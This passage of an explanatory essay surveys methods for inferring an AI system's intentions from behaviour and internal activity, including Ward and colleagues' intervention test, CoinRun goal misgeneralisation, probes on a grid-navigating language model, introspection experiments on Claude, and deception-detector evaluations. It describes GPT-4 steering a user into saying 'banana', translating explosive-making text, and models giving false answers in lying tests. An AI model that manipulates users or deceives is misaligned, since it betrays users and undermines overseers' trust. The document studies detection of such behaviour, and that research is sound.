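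Bellot and colleagues also calculate how strongly the AI could prefer A or B. The second drug changes nothing for the 40% who already have that blood pressure. They contribute 0.4 to the average for B and 0.2 to the average for A, which puts B ahead by 0.2. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond at that level. At one extreme, the AI might believe that A would cure all of them and B none, which would put B at 0.2 − 0.6 = **−0.4** relative to A. At the other extreme, it might believe the reverse. B would then be ahead by 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, which puts A at **−0.8** relative to B.

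The AI's preference for B over A could have been anywhere from −1 to 1, and the data have narrowed this range to −0.4 to 0.8. But the new range includes zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. She could rule one out if most of the original patients had already had the new blood pressure. Suppose 90% had, and their results put B ahead by 0.5. The other 10% could change this by at most 0.1 either way, so a competent AI would certainly choose B.

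Relaxing the assumptions makes prediction harder. If the AI's beliefs about the original patients may be slightly wrong, the two limits move to about −0.55 and −0.88 in one calculation. If it is pursuing something that closely tracks recovery, rather than recovery itself, they can move to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, but not how, she can't rule out either treatment, however much data she has.

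An observer can narrow the range by watching the AI in several environments or by learning more about the causal relationships, such as which hidden factors affect both blood pressure and recovery. The surest method would be to watch the AI treat patients who are taking the second drug, but the observer would then be recording its choice instead of predicting it.

These limits come from uncertainty about the AI's beliefs, not its goals, but beliefs can affect what an agent intends. Suppose that every raid by Bratman's two bomber pilots has destroyed both the munitions plant and the school, and that both pilots correctly predict how often a raid leads to surrender. Their records could then be identical even though their beliefs differ, and under Ward and colleagues' definition, that difference means only Terror Bomber intends the children's deaths.

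Bellot and colleagues show that some questions about an AI's intentions remain open whatever it does. They say that an AI "intends" to be fair if its own causal model implies that the people it treats would do equally well had they belonged to a different group, such as another sex. If 70% of one group recover, the AI might believe that belonging to the other group would have changed this rate by anything from a fall of 70 percentage points to a rise of 30. The range always includes zero, so the AI's behaviour can never prove that it intends to be unfair in this sense. The range also always spans 100 points, so its behaviour can't show that it is even close to fair.

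## Testing intentions by changing the situation or looking inside

An observer can change the situation so that two possible intentions would lead to different behaviour, rather than wait for this to happen. For example, a neighbour who suspects that the man is pumping to kill the party chiefs can tell him that they are already dying of something else and see whether he carries on. If his reaction leaves her unsure, she might hope to find the intention in his brain.

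### Guaranteeing the outcome

The definition that Ward and colleagues applied to Bob's garage fire uses the agent's own utilities and beliefs, which the neighbour can't see. They therefore add a behavioural test, for which she only has to change the situation and watch what the agent does. An agent that follows policy π behaviourally intends a set of outcomes Y if:

Γ(situation) = π, but Γ(situation with Y fixed as it would be under π) ≠ π

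Here Γ gives the policy the agent would follow in each version of the situation. Y must again be minimal, so the agent would keep its original policy if the observer fixed fewer outcomes or fixed them in fewer circumstances.

Suppose the neighbour tells the man that the chiefs have already taken a fatal dose, and he believes her. A plotter would go home because he has no further reason to pump, while a labourer would keep pumping to earn his wages. If the foreman instead paid the man in advance and let him leave, a labourer would go home and a plotter would stay.

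Ward and colleagues prove that the test agrees with their subjective definition under two conditions:

1. Whatever the observer changes, the agent adopts a policy with the highest expected utility.
2. The agent follows π instead of the alternative only if π is strictly better. If the two are equally good, it takes the alternative.

The proof relies on the fact that fixing outcomes as they would be under π makes no difference to an agent that follows π. Suppose the agent switches to another policy once the observer has fixed Y. By condition 1, the new policy must be at least as good as π. Since π is worth the same as before, this gives the inequality in the subjective definition. Conversely, suppose the inequality holds. If the alternative policy is strictly better than π with Y fixed, the agent switches by condition 1. If it is only equally good, the agent switches by condition 2.

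Condition 2 matters if the plotter finds pumping neither pleasant nor tiring. Once the deaths are certain, he has no reason to prefer going home. If he kept pumping out of habit, the neighbour would wrongly conclude that he hadn't been trying to kill anyone.

Condition 1 is a strong assumption about rationality. It rules out the reversed labourer, who hates wages and always does what is worst for him. He too would go home if paid in advance, so his behaviour alone can't show that he was after the money. But the assumption also lets an observer infer more about an agent's beliefs than they could from watching it in only one environment. Ward and colleagues cite a result by Jon Richens and Tom Everitt that an agent's responses to interventions reveal its causal model if it responds optimally to all of them.

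The definition also covers many things that people wouldn't normally say have intentions. A thermostat turns off the boiler if someone warms the room by lighting a fire, so by this test it intends the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that the definition is broad, and say it is more appropriate for systems that we can better model as rational agents.

### The agent that ran past the coin

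CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs past obstacles and enemies to collect a coin. The character normally starts at the left end of the level, and the coin is at the right end. An agent that learns to play this version could be trying to get the coin or to reach the right end, and both aims would earn it the same rewards.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues separated the two by moving the coin after training. The agent ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, even when they put the coin directly in front of it. Ward and colleagues conclude that the agent didn't intend to get the coin, since having it within reach didn't change what the agent did. Another agent, trained on levels with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when a coin was in front of it, so by the same test it did intend to get the coin.

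The experiment doesn't quite match the definition, because an agent still has to collect a coin that is in front of it. Awarding the coin however the agent moved would match more closely. The result also doesn't establish what the first agent was trying to do. If it intended to reach the end, it should behave differently when it starts there. An agent that had only learned to press "right" might keep pressing it even when blocked by the wall.

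A full test would also have to cover combinations of outcomes, since an agent with two sufficient reasons may stop only when both outcomes are guaranteed. With 20 possible outcomes, there are 2²⁰ − 1 combinations, more than a million. Ward and colleagues admit that checking them all is infeasible and claim only that the coin was not a *sufficient* reason for what the first agent did.

### Early tests on a language model

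Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a 2023 language model that newer ones have replaced. They report a handful of conversations, which illustrate the method but are weak evidence about language models in general.

In one conversation, a user who thought they were having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first reply to make the user seek help.

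In another experiment, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already suggested a banana, it agreed, but if the user had suggested an apple, it kept hinting. By the test, it intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple". When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey" and then "banana".

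The test gave a stranger result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English. GPT-4 translated them, but it refused the same request when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Because GPT-4 changed its behaviour once the user's knowledge was guaranteed, the test implied that it had translated the text *in order to* teach the user how to make explosives.

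Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it. They compare this with a case in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car through nerves, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to kill him in this way because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. If GPT-4 was similarly unaware of what it was translating, the test ascribed to GPT-4 an intention it didn't have.

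The other explanation is that GPT-4 understood the text all along, but the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. Ward and colleagues say that in that case, teaching the user may have been intentional, but the refusal would be poor evidence of this, because GPT-4's reason for refusing wasn't that the user already had the knowledge.

The test was flawed because the added sentence both guaranteed an outcome and named the explosive. A better test would include a third conversation in which the user names C-4 and says that they *don't* know how to make it. If GPT-4 refused there too, the refusal would not depend on what the user already knew. This problem is hard to avoid with a system that interacts only through conversation, because the observer has to guarantee an outcome by describing it, and the description can affect the reply in other ways.

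### How well a policy serves a result

Investigators can't always rerun events with one outcome guaranteed. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, consider a self-driving car that has hit a pedestrian. They ask how close the car's policy came to being the best possible policy for causing a collision:

ρ = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

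P is the probability of a collision under the car's policy. P_min and P_max are the lowest and highest probabilities under the policies the investigators consider realistic, which exclude crawling along an empty road. Suppose these are 2% and 82%. A car with a 10% chance of hitting the pedestrian scores 0.1, and one with a 74% chance scores 0.9. If the road is so icy that every policy gives nearly the same chance of a collision, the investigators draw no conclusion, because the car had too little influence over what happened.

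This measure can score a side effect as highly as an aim. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the household will die if the labourer pumps, and no chance if he doesn't. Pumping maximises the probability of their deaths, so he scores 1, just like the plotter. Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only to measure *evidence* of intentional behaviour. They also recommend looking at similar scenarios, such as one in which the car had been going more slowly or the pedestrian had been visible sooner. For the pump, a useful scenario would be an unpaid holiday. The labourer would stay at home and score 0, bringing his average down to 0.5, while the plotter would still average 1. But the investigators have to think of a scenario that separates the wages from the poison.

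### The machine that looks up its answers

All these methods use behaviour as evidence. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that even complete knowledge of how something would behave can't settle whether it thinks. He imagined programmers who list every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. Their machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with what has been typed so far, and types the next line. Block's argument is:

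1. The machine would reply as sensibly as a thinking person to anything anyone typed.
2. The machine has no intelligence of its own, since the programmers did all the thinking.
3. Therefore, whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the inner process that produces it.

The argument also applies to intentions. A machine at the pump could have a table listing what a plotter would do after every possible sequence of events, including any announcement about the chiefs' health. It would pass the behavioural test for intending the chiefs' deaths, although it would only be looking up entries in the table.

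Critics reply that nobody could build such a machine, because the list would be too long to store. If each speaker had only ten sensible remarks to choose from, a conversation of 100 remarks could go in 10¹⁰⁰ ways. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber has argued on these grounds that a machine that passes a long enough conversational test can't have done it by memorising. Block had anticipated the objection about size, but he was asking what intelligence *is*, so he thought a merely conceivable machine was enough to make his case.

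Others reject the second premise. Someone who thinks that having a mind is nothing more than having the right dispositions can say that the table has a mind, and that we find this hard to believe only because its workings are so simple. One could also say that the intelligence in the conversation belongs to the programmers, much as the intelligence in a letter belongs to its writer. Block could agree, since this view makes the machine's history and workings relevant.

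The reply about size is the most useful to an observer. A real machine that responds sensibly to enough different situations has to generate its responses from something much smaller than a list of them. So flexible behaviour is good evidence of some inner process, even if Block is right that it could occur without one.

Looking inside a look-up table would not reveal intentions either. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) make this point about lying in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Some of the answers might be false and misleading, but the table would store them in the same way as the honest ones. An internal lie detector works only if a system's lies share some internal feature.

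### Reading a choice from a brain scan

People have inner states that reveal something about what they are going to do. In *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain* (2007), John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues asked participants in a scanner to decide privately whether to add or subtract two numbers. The numbers appeared only several seconds later. Participants then picked an answer from several on the screen, which revealed their decision.

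During the delay, the participants couldn't start calculating because they hadn't seen the numbers, and they couldn't prepare a hand movement because they didn't know where the answer would be. The researchers trained a computer program to tell the two choices apart from patterns of brain activity, then tested it on scans not used in training. The program was right about 71% of the time using activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, compared with 50% for guessing.

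This supports the view that an intention for the future is a state of the person, since participants had one during the delay, before they began to act on it. But the program may not have detected the intention itself. Someone who has decided to add will probably also be thinking about addition, and the scans may have picked up that thought rather than the commitment.

The program also had only two options to choose between, and the researchers knew what they were. Suppose the neighbour had a scanner that could tell poisoners from wage earners with the same 71% accuracy. If one man in a hundred is a poisoner, a positive result would raise the probability of poison to:

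(0.01 × 0.71) / (0.01 × 0.71 + 0.99 × 0.29) ≈ 0.024

This is a much smaller change than she got from seeing him work on one unpaid holiday.

### A map inside a language model

Researchers can examine an artificial system much more closely than a brain, because they can record all its internal activity and rerun it as often as they like. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI. They showed it 300 grids as text and asked it to move to a goal square in each, one step at a time. The grids ranged in size from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and in difficulty from no obstacles to a full maze.

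The model made an optimal move more often on easier grids. Its accuracy fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model hadn't just learned to favour one direction.

In one variant, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it reached the goal every time. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless, and the model picked up the key in only 17% of runs. This test is much like Ward and colleagues', since removing the door guarantees the clear path that the key was needed for. The result suggests that the model usually collected the key in order to open the door. But the model was still somewhat drawn to the key, since 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned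 to associate keys with progress in games.

A model may make a bad move because it isn't pursuing the goal or because it is mistaken about where the goal is. To find out which, Arghal and colleagues trained probes, which are small programs that estimate facts from a model's internal activity. Their best probe identified the contents of about 70% of squares, and its best estimates of the goal's and the model's positions were off by less than two squares on average.

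On average, 82.5% of the model's moves made sense on the map that the probe had recovered. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the recovered map, which suggests that many of the errors came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

But the real grid, which averaged about 87% across the five grid sizes, predicted the model's moves slightly better than the recovered map did. If the map showed what the model believed, we would expect the opposite. Arghal and colleagues think this is because they reduced a blurred map to one position each for the goal and the model. Allowing several likely positions improved the fit, but also made it easier for any move to count as sensible. Luck probably accounts for some of the 57.9% too, since two of the four possible moves on an open grid often lead towards the goal.

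Another probe was used to predict the model's next ten moves from its activity. It predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time just before the model reasoned in writing and 66.5% just after, compared with 25% for random guessing. For the next five moves together, its accuracy was higher before the reasoning than after, at 7.3%. Guessing would get all five right about 0.1% of the time. Random guessing is easy to beat because routes often repeat the same move, but the results still suggest that the model's activity contained some information about its route before it wrote anything down.

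The probes show that the model's internal activity contains information about the grid, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of that activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Replacing it in a single layer, at the points the probes had read from, had no effect. The map recovered by the probes may therefore be a by-product of whatever determines the moves.

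### Disowning a word

A user can write the start of a language model's reply and let the model continue. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used this to study whether models can tell what they meant to say. He showed versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He then replaced the answer with a random word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models typically called it an accident.

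A model could work this out by rereading the conversation and noticing that "bread" has nothing to do with the sentence. To see whether it also consulted its earlier internal activity, Lindsey recorded the pattern that occurs when the model is about to talk about bread. He then added that pattern while the model was processing the sentence, without changing the text of the conversation. This made Claude Opus 4.1 significantly less likely to call the word an accident, and it sometimes invented a reason for having chosen it. The participants who explained choices they hadn't made did something similar.

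Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. In one control, he added the pattern for an unrelated word. In another, he added the right pattern only after "bread" had appeared, which didn't have a similar effect. So whether the model accepted a word depended partly on what had happened inside it beforehand.

It is less clear that the added pattern amounts to an intention. A person can have bread on their mind without intending to say "bread". In a related experiment, Lindsey added a pattern while a model read a sentence and asked what word it was thinking about. This worked best about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. Adding the pattern there had little effect on whether the model disowned a word. That effect was strongest slightly past halfway. If a single state made the model both produce a word and accept it as its own, we might expect the same layer to work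 for both. Lindsey concludes that several mechanisms are involved.

Most of the later criticism concerns another of his experiments, in which he told models that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether they noticed one. Opus 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept about 20% of the time under the best settings, and gave no false alarms in 100 trials. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which the prompt's wording pushed a model towards a concept but nobody directly altered its internal activity. Four openly available models often reported an injection anyway. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models were detecting that *something* was unusual. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) also found that results in open models depended heavily on the prompt, although some evidence of introspection remained after its controls.

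This criticism applies less directly to the experiment with "bread". Lindsey also tried adding the pattern for an unrelated word, which is unusual too, to rule out effects of interference in general. But Singh and colleagues also ask whether a model represents its own states or is merely affected by them. Claude might just compare "bread" with its earlier activity and call the word an accident when they don't match, without representing itself as having intended anything. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) notes that Lindsey didn't investigate the mechanisms behind his results, so they don't settle whether Claude represents its own intentions.

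Newer models also recognise inserted text only some of the time, and Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that the models' answers can depend on superficial cues such as formatting.

### When beliefs and goals are both uncertain

Smith and colleagues give a more general reason for caution about language models. An observer can often infer an agent's beliefs, desires or actions from the other two. Animals usually want food, safety or a mate, so researchers can infer what an animal believes from what it does. It is much less clear what a language model wants, if anything, and changing a few words of the prompt can change its beliefs.

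In one test for dishonesty, the prompt tells the model that it is a secret service agent and that there has been a security breach. The president then asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro said that it was, which the test would count as a lie. But it also described its own rigid posture and racing pulse, as if it were writing a story, so it may have been giving a character a false line without trying to deceive the reader.

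Smith and colleagues also told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. When they later told it to stop role-playing and describe itself, it usually still claimed to be Qwen, whereas it readily dropped the characters it played in the dishonesty tests. They suggest that the prompt had changed what Gemini believed about itself. A false answer could therefore be a lie, fiction or an honest mistake, and these involve different intentions.

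It is also hard to catch a model acting against its words if all it does is talk. Smith and colleagues think that models that write software or use other tools may therefore be easier to interpret, although their behaviour can also have more possible explanations. The reasoning that many models write before they answer is another source of evidence. A model can state its plan there, as GPT-4 did when it was trying to get the user to say "monkey", but models don't always write down what determines their answers.

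These difficulties don't show that language models lack intentions. Smith and colleagues agree with Dennett that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it does. On this view, a model might have a belief that no probe could find, because no single internal state corresponds to it.

### Linking an inner state to an intention

The studies of inner states all relied on behaviour at some stage. Haynes and colleagues knew which scans to label "adding" because the participants went on to add. Arghal and colleagues trained their second probe on moves the model went on to make, and Lindsey recorded his pattern for bread when a model was about to talk about bread. This supports the general objection that nobody can recognise an inner state as an intention without first knowing what it leads the agent to do.

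The objection is right about where the evidence comes from, but inner evidence isn't redundant. Someone can mark a thermometer using ice and boiling water, then use it to measure a warm bath. Similarly, the neighbour could scan many men on unpaid holidays, when poisoners and wage earners behave differently, and look for a pattern that distinguishes the two groups. She could then look for that pattern on a paid day, when both groups behave alike. She would have to assume that the pattern plays the same role on both days, which she could check only by testing it in more situations.

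The link also needn't depend on the individual's own behaviour. Lewis's faulty calculator counted as storing a number because of what the same state does in other calculators. A scan might likewise show that a paralysed man intends to raise his arm, because the same pattern of brain activity leads people who can move to raise theirs.

Inner evidence helps less when two interpretations agree about all possible behaviour. A brain scan might reveal a state that guides the labourer towards his wages. Someone who thinks this man is the reversed labourer could accept that finding but call the state an aversion that the rest of his brain reverses. To reject that description, we would still have to assume that people generally pursue what they want.

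But some hypotheses that behaviour can't separate differ inside the agent. If Davidson is right about reasons and causes, the labourer who loathes the chiefs may still be pumping only for his wages. To find out, a researcher would have to trace whether his hatred helped cause his arm to move. This should be easier in an artificial agent, whose internal states researchers can change one at a time. So far, though, Arghal and colleagues could change their model's moves only by replacing activity in every layer at once, which is too coarse to separate one reason from another.
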